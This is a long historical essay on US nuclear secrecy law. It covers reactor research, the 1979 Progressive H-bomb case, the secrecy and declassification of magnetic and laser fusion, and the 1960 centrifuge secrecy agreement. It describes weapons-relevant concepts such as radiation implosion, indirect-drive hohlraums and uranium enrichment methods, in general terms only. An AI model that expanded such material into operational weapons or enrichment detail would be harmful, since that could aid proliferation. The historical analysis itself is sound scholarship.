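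Before these changes, a university group or company without ties to the Commission could do little reactor research. The best descriptions of the damage come from people who testified to Congress in favor of looser rules. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, said in 1957 that the real handicap was that only a favored few knew what problems current reactors had, not that too few reports were released. He said only those few could be expected to have ideas for solving the problems. He added that the field had produced few patentable ideas, but this is weak evidence about secrecy because he blamed the shortage partly on the Act's limits on atomic patents.

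Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, said that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was public, so outsiders dared to publish only "what they know to be stale." University teachers had to keep to basic material and whatever they knew the Atomic Energy Commission had released, which left advanced students behind current work in the field.

In 1956 a panel reporting to Congress recommended taking all reactor technology out of Restricted Data and limiting born secrecy to weapons. K. E. Fields, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the secrecy rules had not interfered with the Commission's duty to encourage wide participation in civilian atomic energy. Neither side offered a count of delayed or abandoned projects. The Commission's actions lend some support to its critics, though. Within about a year it released most of the reactor information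 they wanted released, mainly so that industry could build and run power plants.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because the 1946 Act also gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material. Even with every report in the Commission's files, a university could not have obtained reactor fuel without the government's help. Research continued in the Commission's laboratories and among its contractors, so the harm was the loss of outside ideas and trained students. That loss was real, but its effect is very hard to measure in years.

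Releasing the information also carried risks. By 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was public, and that knowledge is useful for weapons as well as power. Quist reports that some of the information released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries toward nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the concern, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain information that it had already declassified. Quist does not say which releases helped which countries, so it is unclear how much keeping the information secret for longer would have hindered them.

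Medical research was among the first subjects the Commission opened, together with radiation instruments and particle accelerators. But in 1947 and 1948 Commission officials told classification officers not to release documents on the Manhattan Project's radiation experiments on people. A federal advisory committee uncovered this in 1995, and Quist repeats the officials' reasons, which included public relations, lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment." None of these was a lawful ground for withholding Restricted Data. Other doctors lost the chance to check the results or object to the methods. The Act made such abuse easy because officials could hide a document by leaving it secret.

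### Private authors before 1979

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar during the war, were the first outsiders to run into the problem. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how they gave seminars on the physics of the bomb in the fall of 1945 and turned their notes into a book. They relied on prewar papers and Smyth's official account, and hoped to show that any capable physicist could work out the supposed secrets. One chapter discussed implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, at a time when even the word was taboo among officials.

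The authors agreed to show the manuscript to the War Department in 1946, before the Act was in force. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, advised the government to make no comment, because the authors could infer from any request for specific cuts which of their guesses were right. Groves wanted the section on bomb design removed anyway, and the authors gave in. The Atomic Energy Commission then worried through 1947 about 30 or 40 copies of the draft already in circulation. When the book appeared in late 1948, it was out of date and attracted almost no attention. A former graduate student who had worked on it had to answer questions about it at a security clearance hearing.

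In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them and 3,000 copies it had already printed. Quist counts this among the disputes over privately created Restricted Data, but it is an awkward example because Bethe had worked at Los Alamos, which gave the Commission a stronger claim over what he published than it would have had over an outsider. The magazine complied, so no court had to decide how far that claim went.

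Hardly anyone tested the limits over the next two decades. In the 1970s a few college students set out to show they could design nuclear weapons from published information, but according to Wellerstein they all agreed to censor themselves. The Act may have deterred people from testing the limits, or perhaps few outsiders wanted to publish bomb designs.

### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, was the first private author to refuse a government request to remove Restricted Data. In February 1979 he finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that readers needed to know that the government's secrecy was futile. It sent a copy to the Energy Department to check its technical accuracy. Officials answered that parts of the article were Restricted Data and the magazine could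 publish if it cut and reworded them. The editors declined, and on March 9 the government obtained a temporary court order against publication.

The government relied on two sections of the Act. One makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The other allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Government lawyers argued that this case was different because Congress had expressly authorized injunctions over Restricted Data, and because Morland's article was technical rather than historical.

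The government did not accuse Morland of using stolen documents, and it admitted that some of his information was public. It argued that he had assembled scattered facts into a correct description that nobody had published before, and that the description was secret even if it was entirely his own work. The magazine replied that other countries could find the same information, and that the Act banned far too much speech. It also argued that ordinary citizens had no fair way of knowing which atomic information the government had declassified.

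Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, remarking that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he found concepts in it that he could not find in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had given in 1931 as an example of what the government could stop. This stretches the example quite far, because an enemy can attack a troopship within days of reading about it, while a country that learned from Morland would first need an atomic bomb and a large, sophisticated industry.

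Warren held that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad. He did not expressly rule on whether information can be born secret, but the House Committee on Government Operations thought his opinion was arguably a tacit acceptance of the doctrine.

Physicists disagreed about whether the article or the government's statements about it gave the secret away. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, himself a physicist, and the weapons expert Jack Rosengren swore for the government that the article described American hydrogen bombs correctly in general terms or better than any earlier publication. Scientists at Argonne and Livermore, two government-funded laboratories, called these public statements a serious breach of security. Department rules forbade weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles. Before the statements, a foreign reader would have had no way of knowing whether a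 freelance writer had guessed right.

There was also evidence that the government had already lost control of some designs. Quist reports that in May 1978 a person without a clearance found a report containing important weapon design information in the open section of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. A year later the same person, looking for material relevant to the *Progressive* case, found another. The mistakes are not surprising, given that in early 1973 about 25 reviewers went through 388,092 documents at Los Alamos in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day. Government auditors later concluded that 6% of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret. These finds make the government's claim to have guarded such information less convincing, though they do not prove that Morland's own ideas were public.

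Scientists who spoke up took a risk. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who wrote three affidavits in the case, later faced an internal investigation over classified information in one of them. When four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn complaining about the government's disclosures, officials classified their letter and kept it classified until the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980, although national publications had already printed it in full.

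No higher court decided who was right. In July 1979 the Supreme Court refused to speed up the appeal because the magazine had itself caused delays. The appeals court heard arguments on September 13, and according to Wellerstein its judges were skeptical that an article based on readily available information could be secret. By then Charles Hansen, a California programmer, had sent a letter with much the same content as the article to several newspapers and members of Congress. The government won an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on September 16 the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the letter's list of recipients, printed it. The next day the government announced that it was dropping both cases because there was no longer any secret to protect.

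The Energy Department told Congress that the Act had been an "effective legal mechanism" because two judges had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the information had become public anyway, and asked whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. A department lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true." The government agreed in 1980 not to prosecute anyone, but the defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs to fight the case, a sum few independent scientists could have risked.

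An Energy Department review begun in 1990 recommended that Congress remove privately created information from Restricted Data, and another, completed in 1997, recommended that Congress end born secrecy altogether. The department's 1998 rule on who may classify private ideas changed much less.

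## Secrecy in fusion research

Controlled fusion means joining light atomic nuclei to release energy, as the Sun does, but slowly enough to run a power plant. The usual fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse readily only at tens of millions of degrees, when the fuel is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. Magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma away from the walls of a chamber. Inertial confinement, or pellet fusion, uses lasers or particle beams to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart. The US government declassified all magnetic confinement research in 1958 but kept important parts of pellet fusion secret until 1993, so the two fields make a natural comparison for studying the effects of secrecy.

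### Three secret programs

The United States and the Soviet Union started their fusion programs mainly to build reactors that could make material for bombs, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). In 1951 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that a large reactor could produce up to 100 grams of tritium a day, or 80 times as much uranium-233, which can fuel an atomic bomb.

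President Juan Perón of Argentina hurried the American and Soviet governments along when he falsely announced on March 25, 1951, that a physicist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The news prompted Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, to invent the stellarator, a magnetic device, and Princeton had a government contract by July. In Moscow, a proposal from Sakharov and Igor Tamm had been awaiting a decision since February, and Stalin approved a full program on May 5. The American effort became Project Sherwood, which the Atomic Energy Commission ran at Princeton, Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge and several universities, according to *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022).

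Britain, the third country with a program, concentrated on the pinch, in which a strong current through the plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. In theory, the temperature rises with the square of the current. The stellarator instead used external coils to twist the magnetic field around a closed tube. Sakharov and Tamm's design, later called the tokamak, combined a current in a ring of plasma with a strong external field.

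The variety of designs may have been a benefit of isolation, since three groups reading each other's papers might have settled on one design too early. But isolation also led to repeated work. American and Soviet scientists separately invented the magnetic mirror, a trap with stronger fields at its ends, and all three countries spent years on pinches, which turned out to be unstable.

Secrecy also divided the Soviet scientists from one another. Even top secret reports used code words, such as "goo" for plasma and "altitude" for temperature. Vitaly Shafranov, who joined the program in 1952, could not read Tamm and Sakharov's original reports until 1958, although he was working on closely related problems. In the United States, Bernstein recalls in *Secrets* that he needed a security clearance to listen to a fusion seminar at Los Alamos in 1957.

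For years Soviet plasmas stayed below about 350,000 degrees. In response, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear program, held a conference in 1955 that was still secret but much more widely attended. It attracted Boris Kadomtsev, a young theorist working on weapons problems at another institute. He soon joined the fusion group and, according to Shafranov, was among the field's ablest theorists ten years later. He is only one recruit, but his case shows that a secret program can miss capable people because they don't know it exists.

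### The vote on Project Sherwood

In April 1956 Kurchatov accompanied the Soviet leaders on a visit to Britain and gave a detailed lecture on fusion at Harwell, the British nuclear research center. Curli describes the lecture as part of a Soviet campaign to improve relations with the West through science. British and American officials also learned from it that the Soviet Union was working on pinches too.

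The Atomic Energy Commission was already considering whether to open Sherwood. At a meeting that April, Britain's John Cockcroft favored releasing the existing results, while a Canadian official wanted complete declassification (meeting notes, Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). In September the commissioners considered a plan to release basic research but keep reactor technology secret. Commissioner Harold Vance said the plan was meant to bring in more scientists, which would raise the chance of a major discovery or shorten the time to a working reactor (minutes, Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). He opposed a smaller release because it would not achieve this.

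The origin of the Soviet program gives Vance's argument some support. In July 1950 Oleg Lavrentiev, a Red Army sergeant on Sakhalin Island, wrote to Moscow with a plan to hold hot fuel inside electrically charged grids. Sakharov doubted that any grid could survive, but the letter led him to think of using magnetic fields instead. This suggests that useful ideas can come from people to whom no official would have thought to give a security clearance. It is not an example of openness succeeding, because Lavrentiev knew nothing of the secret work.

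Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried about helping the Soviet Union. He and Commissioner Willard Libby disagreed about the effects of the government's 1945 release of the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. Libby thought the release had improved the American process. Strauss replied, according to the Commission's minutes, that the Russians had probably based their own process on it. Neither man offered evidence at the meeting. Libby was hardly neutral. Quist lists him among the four senior reviewers who had pressed General Groves for openness in 1946. The commissioners voted three to one, with Strauss against, to approach Britain about a joint guide based on the plan.

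### ZETA

The British built ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch at Harwell that was the largest fusion machine in the world when it started up in July 1957. On August 30 it began producing large numbers of neutrons, which deuterium gives off when it fuses. *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy* (2018), an article from ITER, the international project building a large tokamak in France, describes how the news leaked. On January 24, 1958, Cockcroft faced 400 reporters. His prepared statement was cautious, but under questioning he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion.

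Spitzer raised doubts in a note that *Nature* published alongside the British results, because the reported numbers contradicted theory. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet experiments, rejected the claim more bluntly. The British team withdrew the claim less than four months after the press conference, because instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons.

Cleared scientists could and did catch mistakes like the one made with ZETA, so ITER overstates the case when it treats the episode as a lesson that fusion research was doomed if national laboratories pursued it in secret. A Soviet group had detected neutrons from a pinch in July 1952, and Artsimovich ended the excitement by insisting on thorough checks, without any outside review. By June 1956, Libby had asked for a report on "the spurious neutron theory," according to minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1956). At about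 the same time, the Commission approved a secret exchange of fusion information with Britain. Secrecy kept most physicists from examining ZETA's neutrons for five months, but the pressure to announce a triumph probably did more damage.

Soviet theorists tried to work out from newspaper reports what kind of machine ZETA was. Shafranov and a colleague concluded that it must resemble a tokamak. They were wrong, but Shafranov said the analysis helped in planning T-3, a large tokamak that later became very important.

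### Geneva and the tokamak

The United States and Britain announced the end of secrecy in magnetic fusion on August 30, 1958, two days before a United Nations conference on atomic energy opened in Geneva. Strauss, who had voted against the 1956 plan, made the announcement for the United States. Quist gives the date as August 30, 1957, almost certainly by mistake. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* places the announcement on the weekend before the 1958 conference. The two governments also approved a joint declassification guide in January 1958, which they would have had little need for if they had released everything the previous August.

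Governments opened the field partly because it was going badly. Richard Post, who led fusion research at Livermore, said scientists had recognized that the problem would be long and difficult and that everyone would gain from sharing information. An Italian official at Geneva noticed that the Soviet delegates were open about fusion but very guarded about other nuclear subjects, and thought this was probably because industrial uses of fusion were still so far away. The comparison with pellet fusion is harder to interpret because officials opened the subject in which they expected to lose least.

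Openness can draw researchers away from a better design to a more fashionable one, and at first it almost ended the tokamak. Spitzer's stellarator attracted the most attention at the Geneva conference, and Kurchatov pressed the head of the T-3 project to build a stellarator instead. Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii, another theorist, compared the two designs and defended the tokamak. They argued that it had a wider chamber for its length, so the walls would disturb the plasma less, and that it could carry a larger current, which was then the only way to heat the plasma. This is Shafranov's account of an argument he won, but Kurchatov's reaction is believable.

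In stellarators and other machines, plasma leaked across the magnetic field much faster than simple theory predicted, a problem known as Bohm diffusion. In 1965, at a conference in England, Artsimovich reported that Soviet plasmas lasted almost 10 times as long as Bohm diffusion should have allowed. Spitzer replied that this did not yet prove they had escaped it. In 1968 the Soviet group announced that electrons in T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees and that Bohm diffusion was definitely absent.

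Some foreign physicists still did not believe the result, so Artsimovich invited a British team to measure the temperature. The team brought five tons of equipment to Moscow and sent laser light through the plasma. Faster electrons spread the wavelengths of the scattered light more, so the spread gives the temperature without relying on how well the plasma is confined. In 1969 the team reported that the Soviet figures were right. By 1970 laboratories in the United States and Europe were closing other lines of research and turning to tokamaks. Princeton, where Spitzer had developed the stellarator, started up a large tokamak in 1975 and reached about 80 million degrees three years later.

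The British measurement is the best evidence that openness sped up fusion research. A foreign team could not have brought its instruments to a secret Soviet machine, and without the measurement Western laboratories would probably have kept doubting the Soviet result. Instead, they turned to tokamaks within about a year. But the plans for T-3 dated from before Geneva, and the field had been open for ten years before the breakthrough. Western laboratories could read about Soviet progress in 1962 and 1965, but they did not give up their own designs until the Soviet results had been independently checked.

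Strauss had feared that openness would mainly help the Soviet Union. By 1966, however, the Soviet fusion effort was twice the size of the American one, and its theoretical work about four times the size, according to an Atomic Energy Commission report that Curli quotes. The Soviet Union also led in the number and variety of major machines. By then, American scientists would have had more to lose if both countries had kept their results secret.

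### Why pellet fusion stayed secret

Pellet fusion is much closer to weapons work. A hydrogen bomb uses x-rays from a fission explosion to compress separate fusion fuel, a process called radiation implosion. Indirect-drive pellet designs do much the same on a tiny scale. Beams heat the inside of a small metal cavity, called a hohlraum, and x-rays from its walls crush the fuel capsule. In direct drive, the beams strike the capsule itself. Indirect drive wastes more energy but can work with less uniform beams.

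The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990), requested by Congress, found that the basic physics of heating, compressing and burning a fuel capsule is the same as in nuclear weapons. In 1989, a fifth of the experiments on Nova, Livermore's largest laser, concerned weapons physics. But the reviewers concluded that capsule experiments alone could never be an adequate basis for designing new weapons, partly because the capsules are much smaller than weapons and involve no fission. The overlap was therefore a good reason to keep some results secret, but not every capsule design would show how to build a bomb.

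The Atomic Energy Commission tried to separate secret fusion research from open research in a series of bulletins. Its *Lasers and Laser Applications* (1969), issued in April, made very powerful short-pulse lasers secret, along with work that used the inertia of surrounding matter to compress or confine plasma. Scientists could still work openly on magnetic confinement, or on heating an isolated, uniform piece of fuel with a focused beam. In June, the Commission replaced the bulletin with nearly identical rules. The Commission's *Lasers and Their Applications* (1970) extended secrecy to theoretical calculations of laser-driven implosion, so a physicist could now produce secret information using only a computer. Under born-secret law, this could apply even to physicists who did not work for the government.

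These rules allowed researchers to discuss heating fuel with a laser but not the more promising idea of compressing it first. This restriction can mislead students as well as rivals, because readers of the open literature may think the weaker approach is the only one.

### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, soon ran into the secrecy rules. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein 2008), he said that the Commission had sent him to a 1968 conference in the Soviet Union, where the laser work he heard about concerned only heating. He then modeled a laser striking a ball of deuterium and tritium. To his surprise, the surface evaporated and the resulting pressure drove the rest of the fuel inward. It is hard to say how independent this discovery was, because Brueckner had learned about radiation implosion as a Los Alamos consultant in 1953.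 He later accepted that this knowledge had somehow influenced his designs.

Brueckner took the idea to Keeve Siegel, whose company, KMS Industries, created KMS Fusion to develop it. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which draws on Wellerstein's research, the two men told the government about their work in October 1969 and officials ordered them to stop. The officials suspected that Brueckner was profiting from what he had learned on government contracts and threatened him with jail.

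John Nuckolls and others at Livermore had been working on laser fusion since 1960, but their work was secret and Brueckner did not know about it. He could therefore argue that he had been first. Bernstein writes that Brueckner filed three patent applications and then a dozen more. A published paper from Livermore would have settled most of this dispute and might have saved KMS from having to rediscover the idea.

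Despite the threats, the Commission eventually let KMS continue, and Brueckner remembered the order to stop causing a delay of only a few months. He also remembered the officials as fair, but Wellerstein notes that his letters from the time give a different impression. KMS Fusion had no contact with the universities working on laser fusion. Secrecy probably contributed to that, although the company also had its own reasons to keep quiet because it hoped to patent a new source of energy.

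Siegel told newspapers that the government was silencing his company. In May 1972 the Commission allowed Nuckolls to speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and in September he and three colleagues published an outline of the method in *Nature*. As a result, KMS lost much of its competitive advantage. Brueckner was upset because the paper contained material that the Commission had not allowed him to publish. The Commission ran the rival laboratory and also decided who could publish first. Physicists who withheld papers in 1940 had at least kept their original submission dates.

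KMS Fusion reported neutrons from its crushed capsules in 1974, but its theory was already in trouble. Brueckner's early calculations, which assumed perfectly even compression, had suggested that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite a capsule. The estimate was too low by a factor of about a thousand. Brueckner left the company in 1974, and in 1975 Siegel had a fatal stroke while asking Congress for support.

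Having more outside critics might not have exposed the error any sooner. The National Research Council describes early optimism about small lasers in the American program generally, including at laboratories with far more money and secret data than KMS had. It took better experiments and computer models to correct that optimism. A few months of delay mattered much less for KMS than its thousandfold error about the laser.

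### Rudakov's talks

The 1972 release left indirect drive secret. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov visited American laboratories and openly described a capsule that converted the energy of an electron beam into x-rays, which then crushed the fuel. He also published the idea in a Soviet journal. After he left, officials in Washington telephoned each laboratory and urged staff to keep the talk quiet and say nothing about its importance, according to a *Science* report quoted in letters reproduced in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002). Scientists joked that the work was secret at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, but declassified in Russia.

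The calls could not undo Rudakov's disclosure to his audience. By 1977 researchers in Osaka had cited his paper in a published quantitative account of a similar process. Other scientists also learned from the attempt at secrecy that the idea was worth studying, much as the gap in American journals had alerted Georgy Flerov during the war.

That year Richard Sigel, a laser fusion researcher near Munich, described indirect drive to Ray Kidder, a physicist from Livermore. Sigel knew that the method was secret in the United States and asked whether his group should concentrate on x-rays or avoid them. Kidder could not comment on the idea and advised the group to study how light interacts with different materials without favoring any of them. A frank answer might have saved Sigel's group some work or drawn useful criticism from them. Livermore's classification officer reported the conversation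 to Washington and warned that waiting for others to publish "may not be the most desirable" policy.

Kidder and Hans Bethe argued about whether to declassify radiation implosion in 1979, during the *Progressive* case. Kidder thought that declassification would speed up pellet fusion. Bethe replied that the groups at Livermore and Los Alamos were very strong and did not need help from outsiders. He also feared that countries such as South Africa and Argentina might build hydrogen bombs if they were given the main idea. Kidder answered that any serious weapons program would search the fusion literature and find the idea there.

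In his last note, Bethe wrote that Kidder was right about two of his documents, one of them the *Science* article. Kidder took this as an admission that the secret had been public since 1976. This was a broad interpretation of one sentence, because Kidder's previous letter had made only narrow points about what those documents showed or cited, and Bethe may have conceded only those points.

### The 1990 review and the 1993 release

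The National Research Council agreed with Kidder that secrecy harmed research. Its committee, led by the physicist Steven Koonin of the California Institute of Technology, wrote that secrecy beyond what was needed to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons "impedes the progress" of the field. Secrecy limited the number and variety of people who could contribute to the physics of fuel capsules and criticize it. The committee thought this was already slowing work on both weapons applications and energy. It added that secrecy and worries about technology transfer limited the role of universities, companies and foreign partners, and that other government rules made international exchanges even harder.

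This is better evidence than Brueckner's complaints or Bethe's confidence, because the committee had visited nearly all the laboratories and read secret results. But it did not estimate how much time the program had lost or name an experiment that secrecy had delayed. Its recommendation to review the secrecy rules was the eighth of nine and was not among its three highest priorities.

The committee was more specific about other problems. Faulty laser glass and too little money had delayed Nova's operation at full energy by several years. The program had also left important experiments undone because it was eager to move on to a much larger machine. After 27 years and $2.5 billion, no existing facility was powerful enough to ignite a capsule, and declassification would not have solved that problem or fixed the faulty glass.

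In December 1993 the Energy Department declassified much of the fusion research that was still classified, as part of an openness initiative under Secretary Hazel O'Leary. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports the department's explanation that foreign researchers were publishing their own results, many of which duplicated earlier American work. By then secrecy was protecting little of that information, foreign groups had spent effort rediscovering it, and American scientists had lost the chance to get credit for it.

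Sublette's *Review of ICF Article* describes a 90-page survey of indirect drive, much of it on capsule and hohlraum designs that had been declassified about a year earlier. That declassification was incomplete. In a later order, *Declassification Determination*, Energy Department official Moury cleared results from LASNEX, Livermore's main computer code for simulating capsules, but only for designs that were not themselves secret.

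### Slow because secret, or slow because hard

Magnetic fusion research progressed slowly even after it was declassified in 1958, which suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. Soviet scientists needed another decade to show that they could hold a plasma at 10 million degrees, and more than sixty years of open publication have not produced a commercial power plant. The difficulty of controlling hot plasma best explains most of the delay. The same difficulty appears in pellet fusion, where early predictions failed because of uneven compression and unexpected instabilities, even though the scientists who made them had full access to secret data.

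The comparison cannot show that secrecy had no effect, because the two fields differed in too many other ways. Weapons funding paid for nearly all American pellet research and supported about 1,250 scientists and engineers in 1990. The program also used underground nuclear tests to check its basic concept. An entirely civilian program would have had more outside critics, but probably less money and no access to such tests. The National Research Council's judgment that secrecy was slowing research is credible, but any delay was probably short compared with the time scientists needed to understand the physics and build adequate lasers.

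In December 2022, Livermore's National Ignition Facility ran the first laboratory fusion experiment, magnetic or inertial, to release more fusion energy than was delivered to the fuel target. It used about two megajoules of laser energy and indirect drive, the method the US government had tried to keep quiet in 1976. Inertial fusion, the more secretive field, thus reached this milestone first, but nearly thirty years after most of its physics became public and with a laser funded from the weapons budget.

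## Secrecy in isotope separation

Uranium enrichment leads to a bomb much more directly than fusion research does. A uranium bomb needs metal that is mostly uranium-235. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. Chemistry cannot separate uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238, and the two isotopes differ in mass by little more than 1%.

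A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center a little richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade, each stage feeding the next. A laser process works because the two isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths. A precisely tuned laser can excite the atoms or molecules that contain uranium-235 and leave the others alone. The excited ones then behave differently enough for a plant to separate them.

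For decades the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers in enormous plants. In 1960 Union Carbide, the company that managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant (Burr, 2015). Such a small centrifuge plant is easy to hide, and in 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist rated the chances of finding one that a government had built in secret as "very poor."

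### How an abandoned method became public

The wartime bomb project gave its centrifuge research to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. But the test machines kept breaking down, and the project dropped the method in 1944. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later argued that a working centrifuge had been possible all along, because the eventual fixes used engineering ideas that mostly dated from around 1900. Wellerstein suggests that the project was too ready to give each method to a single laboratory under one scientist. A second group might have found the fixes, though a project so short of time might have chosen one laboratory even without secrecy.

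Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner, worked out fixes for the centrifuge there with Max Steenbeck and others. After his release in 1956 he promoted the machine in Western Europe and the United States. He spent part of 1958 and 1959 at the University of Virginia, showing Beams's group how to build it, on a project that was apparently unclassified. His progress reports included diagrams and photographs. The US government decided in 1960 that centrifuges should be secret, just after the university had described one in open reports.

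### The 1960 agreement with European governments

In February 1960 Union Carbide reported that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. It estimated that highly industrialized countries such as West Germany could produce bomb material in about five years. Israel or Brazil could start making weapons in about six and a half years, and Cuba or Egypt in about eight, with help from an industrial country. The Atomic Energy Commission's research director told other officials that the technology was within reach of 20 countries.

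Classifying American work alone would have achieved little. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, American officials thought West Germany was ahead, and German and Dutch research was unclassified and commercial. The United States had been able to stop a German firm from selling three small centrifuges to Brazil in 1954 only because the occupying Allies still controlled German nuclear exports, and Brazil got the machines a few years later.

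Several officials had doubts about secrecy. Arthur Hartman of the State Department warned that it could "hold back development" and that German companies might suspect a scheme to protect the American monopoly on reactor fuel. Karl Carstens, a senior West German diplomat, feared that classification would look like secret weapons research, which could put Germany in breach of its treaty commitments. He suggested that German scientists regulate themselves, much as American physicists had in 1940. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was worth trying.

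An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found all three governments receptive to secrecy about centrifuge research. Britain had already classified its own. The United States then sent them a guide to what should be classified, including the design and operation of cascades, whole plants and "new and improved" centrifuges. West Germany announced in October that it would classify its research, and the Netherlands followed in early 1961. The governments never made the understanding a treaty, and it became known as a gentlemen's agreement.

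By then the Germans had published a good deal about how gas flows inside a centrifuge and how to connect machines. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, thought the unpublished practical know-how might still be worth protecting. But British experts pointed out that a country could perhaps make bomb material from the published information, even if uneconomically. This was a serious weakness in the agreement. A government that wants a few bombs can put up with machines that would be too poor for a company selling reactor fuel, which has to compete on price. Secrecy about improvements was therefore likely to hinder commercial users more than a weapons program.

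The negotiations also drew public attention to the technology. In August a trade newsletter, *Nucleonics Week*, reported the confidential talks. After the first leak, a German diplomat said that if this was what Americans called classification, his government might be better off without it. In October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb.

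In September 1960 Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research at the University of Bonn, told Commission officials that state secrecy discouraged research and investment. He thought the secrecy came a "bit late" but might be marginally useful in slowing the spread of weapons. Beams, who was at the meeting, did not want Groth, for security reasons, to visit his laboratory in Virginia, where Zippe had been writing unclassified reports little more than a year earlier.

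### Four companies stop their research

American companies wanted centrifuges for making reactor fuel. McCone said that General Electric and Dow Chemical hoped to develop them without secrecy. According to Hewlett's study for the House Committee on Government Operations, the Commission found it hard to refuse outright because private European companies had done much of the recent research. Shutting American firms out would put them at a disadvantage in an export market that the U.S. government wanted to capture.

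The Commission instead extended its permit system to centrifuges in April 1961. Companies could see the Commission's secret data if they followed its security rules and gave it access to their own results. A firm that did not want the data and worked only from European papers and its own ideas would still have to accept these terms, including secrecy.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors were so far ahead of the companies that its staff proposed ending private access to government data while letting the companies continue with their own ideas. But Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did. It is unclear whether the Commission could have forced them to stop, because its authority over private ideas was still unsettled. Companies that needed its cooperation in other nuclear business probably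 did not want to challenge it.

Nobody knows what the four companies would have achieved without the Commission's terms. Hewlett describes private centrifuge work by 1964 as modest compared with the Commission's own program, which suggests that the loss was small. But the companies had by then worked under those terms for three years, which may partly explain why they had done so little.

### Why Europe took the lead

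In March 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The following year their industrial partners founded Urenco to sell enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States still relied on gaseous diffusion.

Wellerstein points out that after 1960 Americans needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while European scientists faced fewer restrictions. But West Germany and the Netherlands had also imposed secrecy by early 1961, so this difference explains less of Europe's lead than it seems to. From then on, the Europeans' main advantage was probably that their governments wanted companies to build centrifuge plants, while the Atomic Energy Commission was pushing them out.

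American investment in diffusion contributed more than secrecy did to the German lead in centrifuges. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, reports that the United States abandoned the centrifuge during the war and later decided it was not a viable alternative to its existing diffusion plants. That decision came years before the 1960 agreement, and by 1960 American officials already thought the Germans were ahead. Secrecy after 1960 cannot have created that lead, though it may have helped preserve it.

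The American centrifuge effort was small. Through 1966, only 600 government and company employees had held clearances for centrifuge technology, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. Secrecy may have kept people out, but the government may also have cleared few people because it saw little need for a second enrichment method. The cleared scientists still had some contact with foreign colleagues. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, studies how American and British scientists and engineers developed a centrifuge together in the 1960s.

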